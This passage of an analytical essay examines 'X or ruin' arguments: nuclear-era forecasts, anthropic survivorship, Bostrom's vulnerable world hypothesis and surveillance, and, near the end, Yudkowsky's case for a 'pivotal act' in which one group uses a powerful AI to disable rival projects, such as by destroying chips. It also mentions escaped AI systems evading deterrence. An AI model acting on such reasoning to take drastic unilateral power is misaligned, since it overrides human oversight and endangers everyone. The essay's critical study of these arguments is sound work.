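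Other accounts make it more plausible that a better plan could have succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some blame the plan's failure on excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, as well as the growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. A fairer-looking proposal might have done better, though it would still have needed Stalin's consent.

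Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) judges Baruch's forecast more kindly, saying that his fearful prophecy "proved all too accurate". That depends on which prophecy we mean. Baruch also said that failure would make every man "the slave of Fear", and decades of living under nuclear threat fit that description. That fear is a real harm of the middle outcome, but it doesn't confirm a forecast of world destruction.

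### Snow's ten years

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent 20 years as an official, made the easiest of these early arguments to check. In a December 1960 talk, published as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he said the world faced an "either-or". Either it accepted limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with a test ban, or China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

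Snow called this a certainty. He argued statistically that if enough states make enough weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. As we saw with constant hazards, that only shows that one will explode eventually. To be even 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, we would need a hazard of about 26% a year, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high.

The dilemma depended heavily on that certainty. "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate," he said. If the "certainty" is only another risk, the sane man has to compare the two risks.

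### What happened instead

| Who, and when | Prediction | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langmuir, 1946 | A Soviet bomb | Perhaps three years | First test in August 1949 |
| Urey, 1946 | Military dictatorship in the United States | Before the bombs fall | No dictatorship |
| Baruch, 1946 | World peace or world destruction | None | Neither |
| Russell, 1947 | World government or ruin | "A very few years" | Neither |
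| Snow, 1960 | Without a test agreement, China and several others have bombs | Six years | China tested in 1964, but few others had followed |
| Snow, 1960 | Without a test agreement, some of the bombs go off | Ten years | No nuclear explosion in war or by accident |

Snow has a partial defence, because the world took a course between the path he called disastrous and the alternative, and he had made no forecast for that. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. Underground tests continued, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile almost doubled during the 1960s.

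The middle course has always needed upkeep, and it lasted partly because governments kept adding to it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, with international inspectors checking that civilian nuclear material didn't end up in weapons, and from 1972 the two countries agreed to limits on their missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen international agreements with verification requirements, and more than 50 years of experience in checking them. Some of those agreements have since ended, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

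Deterrence probably mattered at least as much as the treaties, and people had thought of it early. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) circulated a draft on atomic strategy, *Atomic Power and World Order*, at Yale four months before Baruch spoke. In the book that grew out of it, Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars, and that a country able to strike back would be dangerous to attack. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan proposed another option, in which the United States would patiently contain Soviet expansion without threats that left Soviet leaders no dignified way to back down. According to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Russell never publicly discussed Kennan's policy. Both options were in print by the time Russell said the world had only a very few years. People who insisted on one world or none had either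 missed these options or decided too quickly that they would fail.

The warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted by frightening governments into acting. That would be to the speakers' credit, and it fits Snow quite well, since he asked for a test ban and got most of one. But it doesn't vindicate Russell's argument, because he had dismissed a ban on making the weapons as futile and said that only a world government would be enough.

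### What 80 years of survival can tell us

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of a nuclear war had been the same every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The record is therefore about 2,000 times as likely under a 1% hazard as under a 10% hazard. Suppose somebody in 1945 was 90% sure of the 10% hazard and divided the rest equally between the other two. After 80 years without a war, they should give the 10% hazard a probability of only about 0.3%. The record is very strong evidence against the expectation of destruction within a few years.

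The record is much weaker evidence that we are safe. It is only about twice as likely under an annual hazard of 0.1% as under one of 1%, so someone who thought the two hazards equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by about two to one. The difference matters because over the next 300 years the 1% hazard gives a 95% chance of nuclear war and the 0.1% hazard gives 26%.

The risk also varied greatly over time. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as 40 to 70 years at 1% a year.

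We can learn more from the near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm.

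Suppose there have been ten such incidents. If the average hazard was as low as 0.1% a year, each must have had less than a 1% chance of leading to war. If each had a 5% chance, the incidents alone would make the average hazard about 0.6% a year. Historians disagree about how close several of them came to war, but I find it hard to believe that the chance was under 1% in the submarine incident.

### The survivorship objection

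This record may not be evidence at all, because if a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count the years. Survivors always look back on a record of survival, whether the danger was large or small. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this kind of bias in 2010 and called it the *anthropic shadow*.

How much it matters depends on how many people a war would leave. Let S be the chance of avoiding war for 80 years, and let w be the number of people alive after a war as a share of the number who would be alive without one. Of all the people who might find themselves asking the question, the share who look back on a peaceful record is

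S / (S + (1 − S)w).

| People left after a war | Hazard 10% a year | Hazard 1% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as without one | 0.02% | 45% | 92% |
| Half | 0.04% | 62% | 96% |
| One in 100 | 2% | 99% | 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a war would kill half the population, the objection barely weakens the case against the 10% hazard. Even if only one person in 100 would survive, a peaceful record is 46 times as likely under a 1% hazard as under a 10% hazard. The evidence disappears completely only if a war would kill everyone.

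Some philosophers doubt that it disappears even then. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The formula also depends on the controversial assumption that we should reason as though we were picked at random from all the people who might exist. The last row of the table therefore shows the most the objection could achieve.

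Survivorship explains some failed forecasts better than others. Russell told his London audience that an atomic world war would probably end all life, so he could argue that nobody would be here to notice if it had happened. Snow couldn't argue this, because a few bombs going off by accident would have left billions of people alive. Survivorship also doesn't explain why there is still no world government, since forming one would have killed nobody. Those who said the middle would soon give way to one extreme or the other therefore still have to explain 80 years without a world government.

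### Farming

Other cases look more favorable to this form of argument. Farming, for example, spread through competition even though it harmed early farmers' health. According to Assadi, hunter-gatherers who lost their land moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone in the world lived by it. A hunter-gatherer band that heard the argument "farm or lose your land" would have been wise to take it seriously.

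Archaeologists and historians dispute parts of this account. James C. Scott pointed out in *Against the Grain* (2017) that people in the Middle East domesticated crops about 4,000 years before the first farming states appeared. In between, many mixed farming with hunting, fishing and gathering. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), described societies that tried farming and then largely gave it up, and argued that people had more choice than the competitive story allows. Even the evidence about health is uncertain, because a skeleton with signs of disease may belong to someone strong enough to live with an illness that killed others before it marked their bones.

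Ancient DNA supports the competitive story for much of Europe, where incoming farmers largely replaced the earlier population. Competition probably did prevail in the end, but mixed ways of life survived for thousands of years first. Farming is therefore a good precedent for the claim that the middle won't last forever, but not for the claim that it won't last the century.

### The Articles of Confederation

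The first union of the 13 American states collapsed much faster. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress couldn't tax anyone or make a state obey it, and a single state could block any amendment. Rhode Island and later New York blocked amendments that would have let Congress collect import duties. Alexander Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* that without a stronger union the states would fight one another. The Constitution replaced the Articles within eight years. Supporters of world government often cite this as proof that a league of sovereign states must either unite or break apart.

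Historians have argued for more than a century about whether the Articles were failing. John Fiske's *The Critical Period of American History* (1888) described a country close to anarchy. Merrill Jensen replied in *The New Nation* (1950) that the economy was recovering and that Congress had real achievements, including a plan for governing the western territories. Charles Beard and, more recently, Woody Holton argued that many supporters of the Constitution wanted to protect creditors and investors from state laws that helped debtors. If they are right, people with an interest in replacing the middle option did so, rather than it collapsing on its own, and we don't know how long it would otherwise have lasted.

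The stronger union wasn't permanently stable either, since the Civil War began 72 years after it took effect. Other confederations lasted for very different lengths of time. The Swiss cantons stayed in a loose alliance for about 500 years, and the Dutch provinces for about 200, until a French invasion. The German Confederation lasted 51 years and ended in a war between its two largest members, while the Federal Republic of Central America broke up in under 20. Anyone who knew only the American case would badly underestimate how long confederations can last.

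### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further than any of these precedents. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he argued that the world is heading for a single end point and guessed that this would take a century or two.

Wendt's mechanism has two parts. Weapons keep making war more costly, which gives states a growing reason to restrain it. People and states also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as equals with rights. Those who don't get it keep fighting for it, so any order that lets the strong attack the weak contains a source of further conflict. Wendt expects this pressure to move the world through five stages:

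1. Rival states accept no shared rules.
2. States recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. States stop settling their disputes by war, but have no duty to protect one another.
4. All states join in defending any member that comes under attack.
5. A world state has the only legitimate right to use organised violence.

This world state could be quite loose, with countries keeping their own armies, governments and cultures as long as none could lawfully use force on its own authority. That is much more attractive than the world state Thiel fears, so someone who accepts Wendt's prediction has no reason to accept tyranny.

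Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that the theory leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt was famous for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", which implies that states can also decide to keep it. Leaders might value sovereignty more than security, or fail to learn from past wars. Wendt replied that free choices are compatible with an inevitable result. Nobody can predict what each government will do, but the desire for recognition works through their choices, and many different series of choices can lead to the same result.

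The reply answers the charge that inevitability and choice contradict each other, but it doesn't show that every path leads to a world state. States might settle permanently at the fourth stage, where everyone is safe enough and has enough recognition to stop pushing for further change. Wendt thinks they wouldn't, because a promise to defend others is only reliable when someone can enforce it, but that is an empirical guess about how much reliability people will demand. A war could also destroy civilisation before the process finishes. So the theory could at most support the prediction "a world state or ruin, eventually", which is too vague to guide decisions this century. The short-term evidence is also mixed. Membership of the United Nations has grown from 51 countries to 193 since 1945, though many countries have also handed some of their powers to bodies such as the European Union.

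### How to use cases like these

It is easy to win this kind of argument by picking a convenient example, such as Snow for a sceptic or the hunter-gatherers for a believer. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down which cases will count before finding out how they ended. The rule might be "every confederation of at least five states since 1500" or "every published forecast from 1945 to 1965 that gave the world a deadline". They can then look up every case that fits and count the collapses as well as the survivals.

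We should also check how many of the cases are independent. Russell, Baruch and Snow made different predictions about the same history. If one lucky decision on a submarine prevented a nuclear war in 1962, it made several forecasts wrong at once. Hatz reports that researchers who study the nuclear precedent worry about this, because there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it.

The last step is to name the differences that could change the answer. Making a nuclear bomb takes scarce material and large plants, which inspectors can look for (Bostrom has asked what would have happened if bombs were easy to make). AI is software that people can copy, although the chips and data centres used to train the largest models are much easier to find. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it for thousands of ordinary purposes.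 AI is also advancing quickly, and no disaster like Hiroshima has persuaded everyone that the danger is real. Hatz argues that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

Most of these differences make a lasting middle course harder to achieve, and the most serious may be about deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked, as far as it did, on leaders who had cities to lose and could usually tell who was threatening them. An AI system that had escaped its developers might have nothing a government could threaten to destroy.

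## Case one: surveillance and world government, or devastation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if someone invented a way for almost anyone to make a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb. He argues that the world could not reliably survive inventions of this kind without far stronger policing and global governance. Many readers think he went further and recommended both.

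### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

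Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been hopeless. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and harsh policing enforces the ban. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb.

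The story describes a technology that ordinary government couldn't handle, but it doesn't show that such a technology exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives some reasons to take the possibility seriously. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned enough chemistry could set the planet alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be in great danger without any warning from experience.

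### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits" the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which he finds in today's world:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
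- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom notes that the 15% figure is more than double the share who died in the two world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic combined. The threshold is far short of extinction, but he chose it to mark a disaster bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control.

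He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual causes devastation | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
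| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If a five-person team needs a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produces a germ that kills billions, a single success would devastate civilization.

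Bostrom gives AI as a possible source of type 2a vulnerabilities. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless one.

### Eliminating the other remedies

Bostrom first considers restricting technology. Stopping all invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A more selective option is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, researchers could avoid developing laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make nuclear bombs easier to build, and work on detecting disease outbreaks. Even if every technology arrives eventually, it helps if the defence comes before the weapon. But this won't be enough if the defence is much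 harder to invent, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

He then considers changing people's motives. This has some promise for type 2a, because only a few states need to become friendlier. For type 2b, he imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

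For type 1, he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. We can reproduce these figures. Let N be the number of people who would use the technology to destroy, and let R be the number needed to cause devastation. Nobody knows R in advance, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Bostrom therefore treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. If R could be anywhere from 1 to 10^k, and N is in that range too, the chance that there are enough destroyers is

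log₁₀(N) / k.

Halving N reduces log₁₀(N) by 0.30, so the chance falls by 0.30/k, where k is the number of tenfold ranges. That is 10 percentage points if k is three and 5 points if k is six.

These reductions match Bostrom's percentages exactly only when the risk starts near 100%. With 1,000 would-be destroyers and six tenfold ranges, halving their number lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, a reduction of one tenth. Halving the risk would require reducing their number to about 32. The effect is small because we don't know R. If we knew that devastation required 800 attackers, going from 1,000 to 500 would prevent it.

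Each narrower countermeasure has a weakness. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery, and restricting materials fails when they are already widely available. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die, and one developer's caution achieves little if others rush ahead.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing could stop the lone attackers of type 1, but it wouldn't stop a state from launching a first strike, and might make the state more dangerous by strengthening its control at home. A global authority could ban first strikes and require every country to limit its emissions and police its own attackers.

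Bostrom rejects the other remedies because each would fail against some vulnerability he can describe. This is a fair test of whether any remedy is enough on its own, but partial remedies can cover one another's gaps. If four remedies each independently stopped half of all dangerous technologies, together they would stop about 94%. In practice they would often fail together, since easy nukes, for example, would defeat secrecy, material controls and deterrence. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how common such cases are, which he would need to do to rule out a combination.

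His preferred pair also has gaps, and he claims only that it would stabilise "most" vulnerabilities. A type 0 disaster is by definition one that even well-coordinated decision-makers would have caused by mistake, so a world government could cause one too. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, adds a danger that policing wouldn't reduce. Useful technologies can make farming, communications and transport so dependent on one another that a small failure spreads through all of them. This danger can be worse when failures are rare, because engineers learn less about the weak points.

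### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras facing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors are watching. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and AI systems check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says the Orwellian name is intentional.

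He calculates that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. In 2019 there were about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, or 0.8% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The same amount is about 1% of today's larger world output at market rates. His estimate is roughly right, but the $140 is an assumption about future prices.

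The cost also depends on false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, and an officer took five minutes to check each recording, the work would require about 370,000 full-time officers. If it wrongly flagged each person every day, the work would require about 135 million. Even at $10,000 a year each, their pay would exceed the whole budget. AI could do most of these checks instead, but then fewer humans would be able to notice abuse.

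The system would also have to be extremely reliable in the worst cases. Bostrom thinks the apocalyptic residual probably includes more than one in a million people, or at least 8,000 worldwide. If each of them tried to release a germ that could kill billions, the police would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. With easy nukes, stopping 99% of attempts would leave about 80 cities in ruins, which is probably below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

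### How "needed for any vulnerability" becomes "needed now"

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government because people already know about them, and he warns readers not to infer that the downsides are minor. He concludes that the hypothesis gives us one reason to strengthen policing and governance. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and other considerations might outweigh it.

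He also suggests starting with partial measures. Governments could track dangerous biological materials and require background checks in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could supply DNA, so that people don't need their own machines to make it.

In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a "general capacity" to deal with easy mass destruction. The word "general" is crucial because guarding against every possible threat takes more than guarding against the likely ones. A family would have to live on a mountain to be safe from any possible flood, but most families near a river need only a decent flood wall. Without "general", the claim becomes that the world needs total surveillance, and since most people assume that dangerous technology is coming soon, they conclude that the world needs it now.

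One online critic, defending political liberty and rapid invention, took Bostrom to mean that if the hypothesis has even a small chance of being true, everyone on Earth must be watched and controlled. The critic quoted Bostrom's remark that it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to lack the means of continuous surveillance, but Bostrom was discussing a hypothetical germ that could kill billions after a single release.

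Readers who add the word "now" have some basis for it, because Bostrom makes a separate argument about timing. A surveillance system takes years to build, and treaties can take decades, but the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it could make oppression more likely. But he also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times could prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

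This is a serious argument for preparing early, but only if the system is worth having. The public would also bear the risk of abuse while the system was on standby. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that somebody would misuse it to take power, the chance over 40 years would be 18%.

### Does technology simply continue?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous. It could mean drawing balls at random or choosing them carefully, and careful choice might avoid the black ones. He proposes mapping possible technologies, like the technology trees in strategy games, so that researchers can recognise and avoid dangerous branches. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who understands how a car's parts fit together well enough to find the fault without knowing every detail of the car.

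The best reply is that the map could itself be dangerous. If easy nukes were possible, anyone who saw them on the map would know most of what they needed to build one. Nielsen describes a similar real case. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but declined to explain it fully. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design. The nuclear material is still hard to get.

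A map also can't show discoveries that nobody yet understands, like fire on Nielsen's magnesium planet. But some dangers are visible early, as laser enrichment was, and avoiding them would reduce the risk without putting everyone under surveillance.

### How much counts as an exit?

The hypothesis could become trivial if "sufficiently exits" means whatever change turns out to be enough, because "disaster will happen unless we do enough to prevent it" is true of almost any danger.

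Bostrom can answer that an exit has to change at least one of his three features: policing, global governance or motives. A cheap vaccine that removed the danger from an engineered germ wouldn't count as an exit, so it would be evidence against the hypothesis. This reply keeps the hypothesis from being trivial, but we still don't know how large an exit has to be. His informal version refers to "historically unprecedented" policing or governance, while his formal definition requires only a sufficient exit. If an ordinary treaty can be sufficient, the hypothesis is easier to accept but gives little support to a Panopticon. Counting only unprecedented control as an exit would make the hypothesis support drastic measures, but it would then need much more evidence.

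Both versions are hard to test. Manheim argues that the full hypothesis could be true even if no single black ball exists, because ordinary technologies could together make civilisation fragile. Nielsen says the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, since it covers all possible future technologies, but that we can still judge how plausible it is.

He also suggests a *friendly world hypothesis*, roughly that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make their destruction nearly inevitable, even under today's semi-anarchic conditions. He thinks there is a continuum between this hypothesis and Bostrom's. For example, a 40% chance that people will gain such capabilities would be an excellent reason for caution, but neither hypothesis would be correct.

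### A world state as the cause of devastation

States have carried out some of the deadliest massacres in history. The online critic notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government with a Panopticon could find anyone who resisted. It might also suppress new industries because they would create rival centres of power. That could delay or prevent the development of defences against the next dangerous technology.

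Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. In a footnote he considers rulers who kill much of their own population once robots can do the work and AI police can crush any revolt. He thinks such rulers would usually have less reason to kill, because their power would be secure and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. This is somewhat reassuring, but rulers have carried out many massacres for ideology or revenge.

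Ćirković adds that oppressive surveillance could create more would-be destroyers. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The idea is plausible, although a novel isn't evidence of how common such people are. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the apocalyptic residual would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the risk, and increasing it tenfold would add only 17 to 33.

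The best answer to the fear of tyranny is to design surveillance that is hard to abuse. Bostrom suggests that the system should need permission from several independent bodies to operate, and that officials should see only what they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of using AI systems as monitors and then wiping their memories. Nielsen wants researchers to investigate "provably beneficial surveillance", which would give very strong guarantees of liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet such companies seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals.

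The comparison is encouraging but limited. Apple must obey courts and can lose customers to rivals, while a world government could change its own rules. Its first constitution might also last for an extremely long time, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so a mistake in the safeguards could be very hard to correct.

### Dealing with one danger at a time

People might be able to find a separate defence for each dangerous technology. Vaccines, air filters and better masks could protect them from engineered germs without anyone wearing a freedom tag. The online critic argues that faster invention would help, because it would shorten the time between a weapon and its antidote.

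The benefit depends on what else speeds up. Suppose that a black ball appears every 20 years and its antidote follows 10 years later, so the world is vulnerable half the time. If all invention happens twice as fast, a black ball appears every 10 years and its antidote follows after five. The world is still vulnerable half the time, so the risk per century is the same. But if there are only five black balls in the urn, doubling the speed reduces the total period of danger from 50 years to 25. The critic's argument therefore works only if the number of dangers is limited, each has an antidote, and people deploy the antidotes faster. Faster deployment is difficult if it means vaccinating billions of people or rebuilding cities.

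Bostrom replies that some weapons may have no adequate antidote, or may arrive with too little warning for anyone to develop one. He suspects that nuclear weapons might be an example. Defences that work against many threats could partly solve the problem of warning, since a good air filter removes germs that nobody has identified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether such defences could eventually support a stable multipolar world. That seems right, but leaving the question open does not show that every middle outcome will fail.

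### The weakest premise

Bostrom's hypothesis becomes a forced dilemma only if we add premises he leaves out. He gives no time horizon, so "at some point" could mean next year or 10,000 years from now.

His threshold for devastation also makes the ranking less obvious. Losing 15% of humanity would be one of the worst events in history, but the survivors could recover, whereas a global tyranny might last much longer. A speaker could replace devastation with extinction, which is easier to rank as worse than tyranny, but would then have to show that technology is likely to cause extinction.

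The collapse premise has more support, though much of it comes from imagined cases. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson said he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked and found no strong trend. This is good evidence that destruction was not steadily getting easier at the time, but weak evidence against a black ball, because a single discovery could suddenly make destruction much easier.

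The weakest premise is that world government is worth its risks. Someone who is sure the vulnerable world hypothesis is true still has to show that people can create a world government without starting a war, and that it will use its powers well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argues that today's semi-anarchy is the stable condition, because countries would feel threatened by any emerging world power and attack it. This may be too pessimistic about a government that countries join voluntarily. Another participant concludes that countries could improve global coordination without creating a world government.

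A rough calculation shows how much depends on these questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of an invention that would devastate the world under present institutions, and targeted measures would halve that risk to 5%. If a Panopticon and a world government would prevent four-fifths of the remaining disasters, they would reduce the risk by a further 4 percentage points. Even if nobody minded wearing a freedom tag, they would do more harm than good if they created more than a 4% chance of an equally bad war or tyranny.

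But if the chance of such an invention were 90%, and targeted measures would prevent only a tenth of the disasters, the same system would reduce the risk by 65 percentage points. That reduction could justify accepting a considerable danger of tyranny.

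## Case two: one group stops every other AI project, or everyone dies

Some AI researchers think superintelligence is a black ball and that somebody will soon build it. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. In 2022 he argued that the first developer with a powerful AI under its control would have to use it to stop all the others. To prevent the same danger, he now wants governments to stop every developer by treaty before anyone builds a system that powerful.

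### What "pivotal act" means

According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term *pivotal act* dates from a 2015 article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, and became common only after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI in 2021. The Arbital article defined pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

It compared AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, and the black ones are fatal while the red ones are wonderful. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be a pivotal act. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be, nor would raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although that would be well worth doing.

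This definition doesn't require force. In one of the article's examples, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. If their nearest rival was six months behind, they would have 5,000 years to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, and they wouldn't have to interfere with the rival.

People often use "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean forcibly stopping every other AI project. On the broad definition, "humanity needs a pivotal act" means little more than that something has to go very right, and a successful treaty would count. Having two definitions makes it easy to argue for this broad claim and then conclude the narrow one, that a single group should overpower the rest.

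### Why weak measures seemed hopeless

Yudkowsky set out his argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. Because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and then weaker and weaker ones. If all the big developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

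Yudkowsky argues that a cautious developer can't solve this by building only weak, harmless AI. A sponge is harmless too, but building one doesn't prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to use a strong AI to stop the others. His usual example is destroying the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power it would take to stop them.

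He also denies that there are any *weak pivotal acts*, meaning pivotal acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Rival developers don't want to stop, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If people could stop these developers without AI, they could do it today. He thinks an AI that can do what people can't is already powerful enough to kill everyone if its builders have made a mistake.

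The five-premise form has a very short horizon, roughly six months to three years after the first AGI. The collapse premise relies on the risk rising as more developers catch up. Suppose six developers could each build a lethal AI, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The world then has a 74% chance of surviving five years if the number of developers stays at six, and a 15% chance if it doubles every year.

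On these numbers, a rule that kept newcomers out but never stopped the original six would still help enormously. Yudkowsky would reject the 1% because he thinks almost any developer who gets that far will kill everyone. If he is right, limiting the number to six achieves nothing. So whether partial limits are useless depends mainly on how hard alignment is.

This pessimism also counts against the pivotal act, because the first group has to run a dangerous AI of its own and get it right the first time. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that nobody was on course to build even that. *AGI Ruin* describes what survival would take, and Yudkowsky didn't present this as a plan that would probably work.

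### The missing premise

Earlier in 2022, Critch had written down a version of the argument that he kept hearing. Dozens of people had made it to him, and at least a dozen of them were serious, although he didn't think most people who worry about AI agreed with them. It has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
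3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to disable all the other projects.

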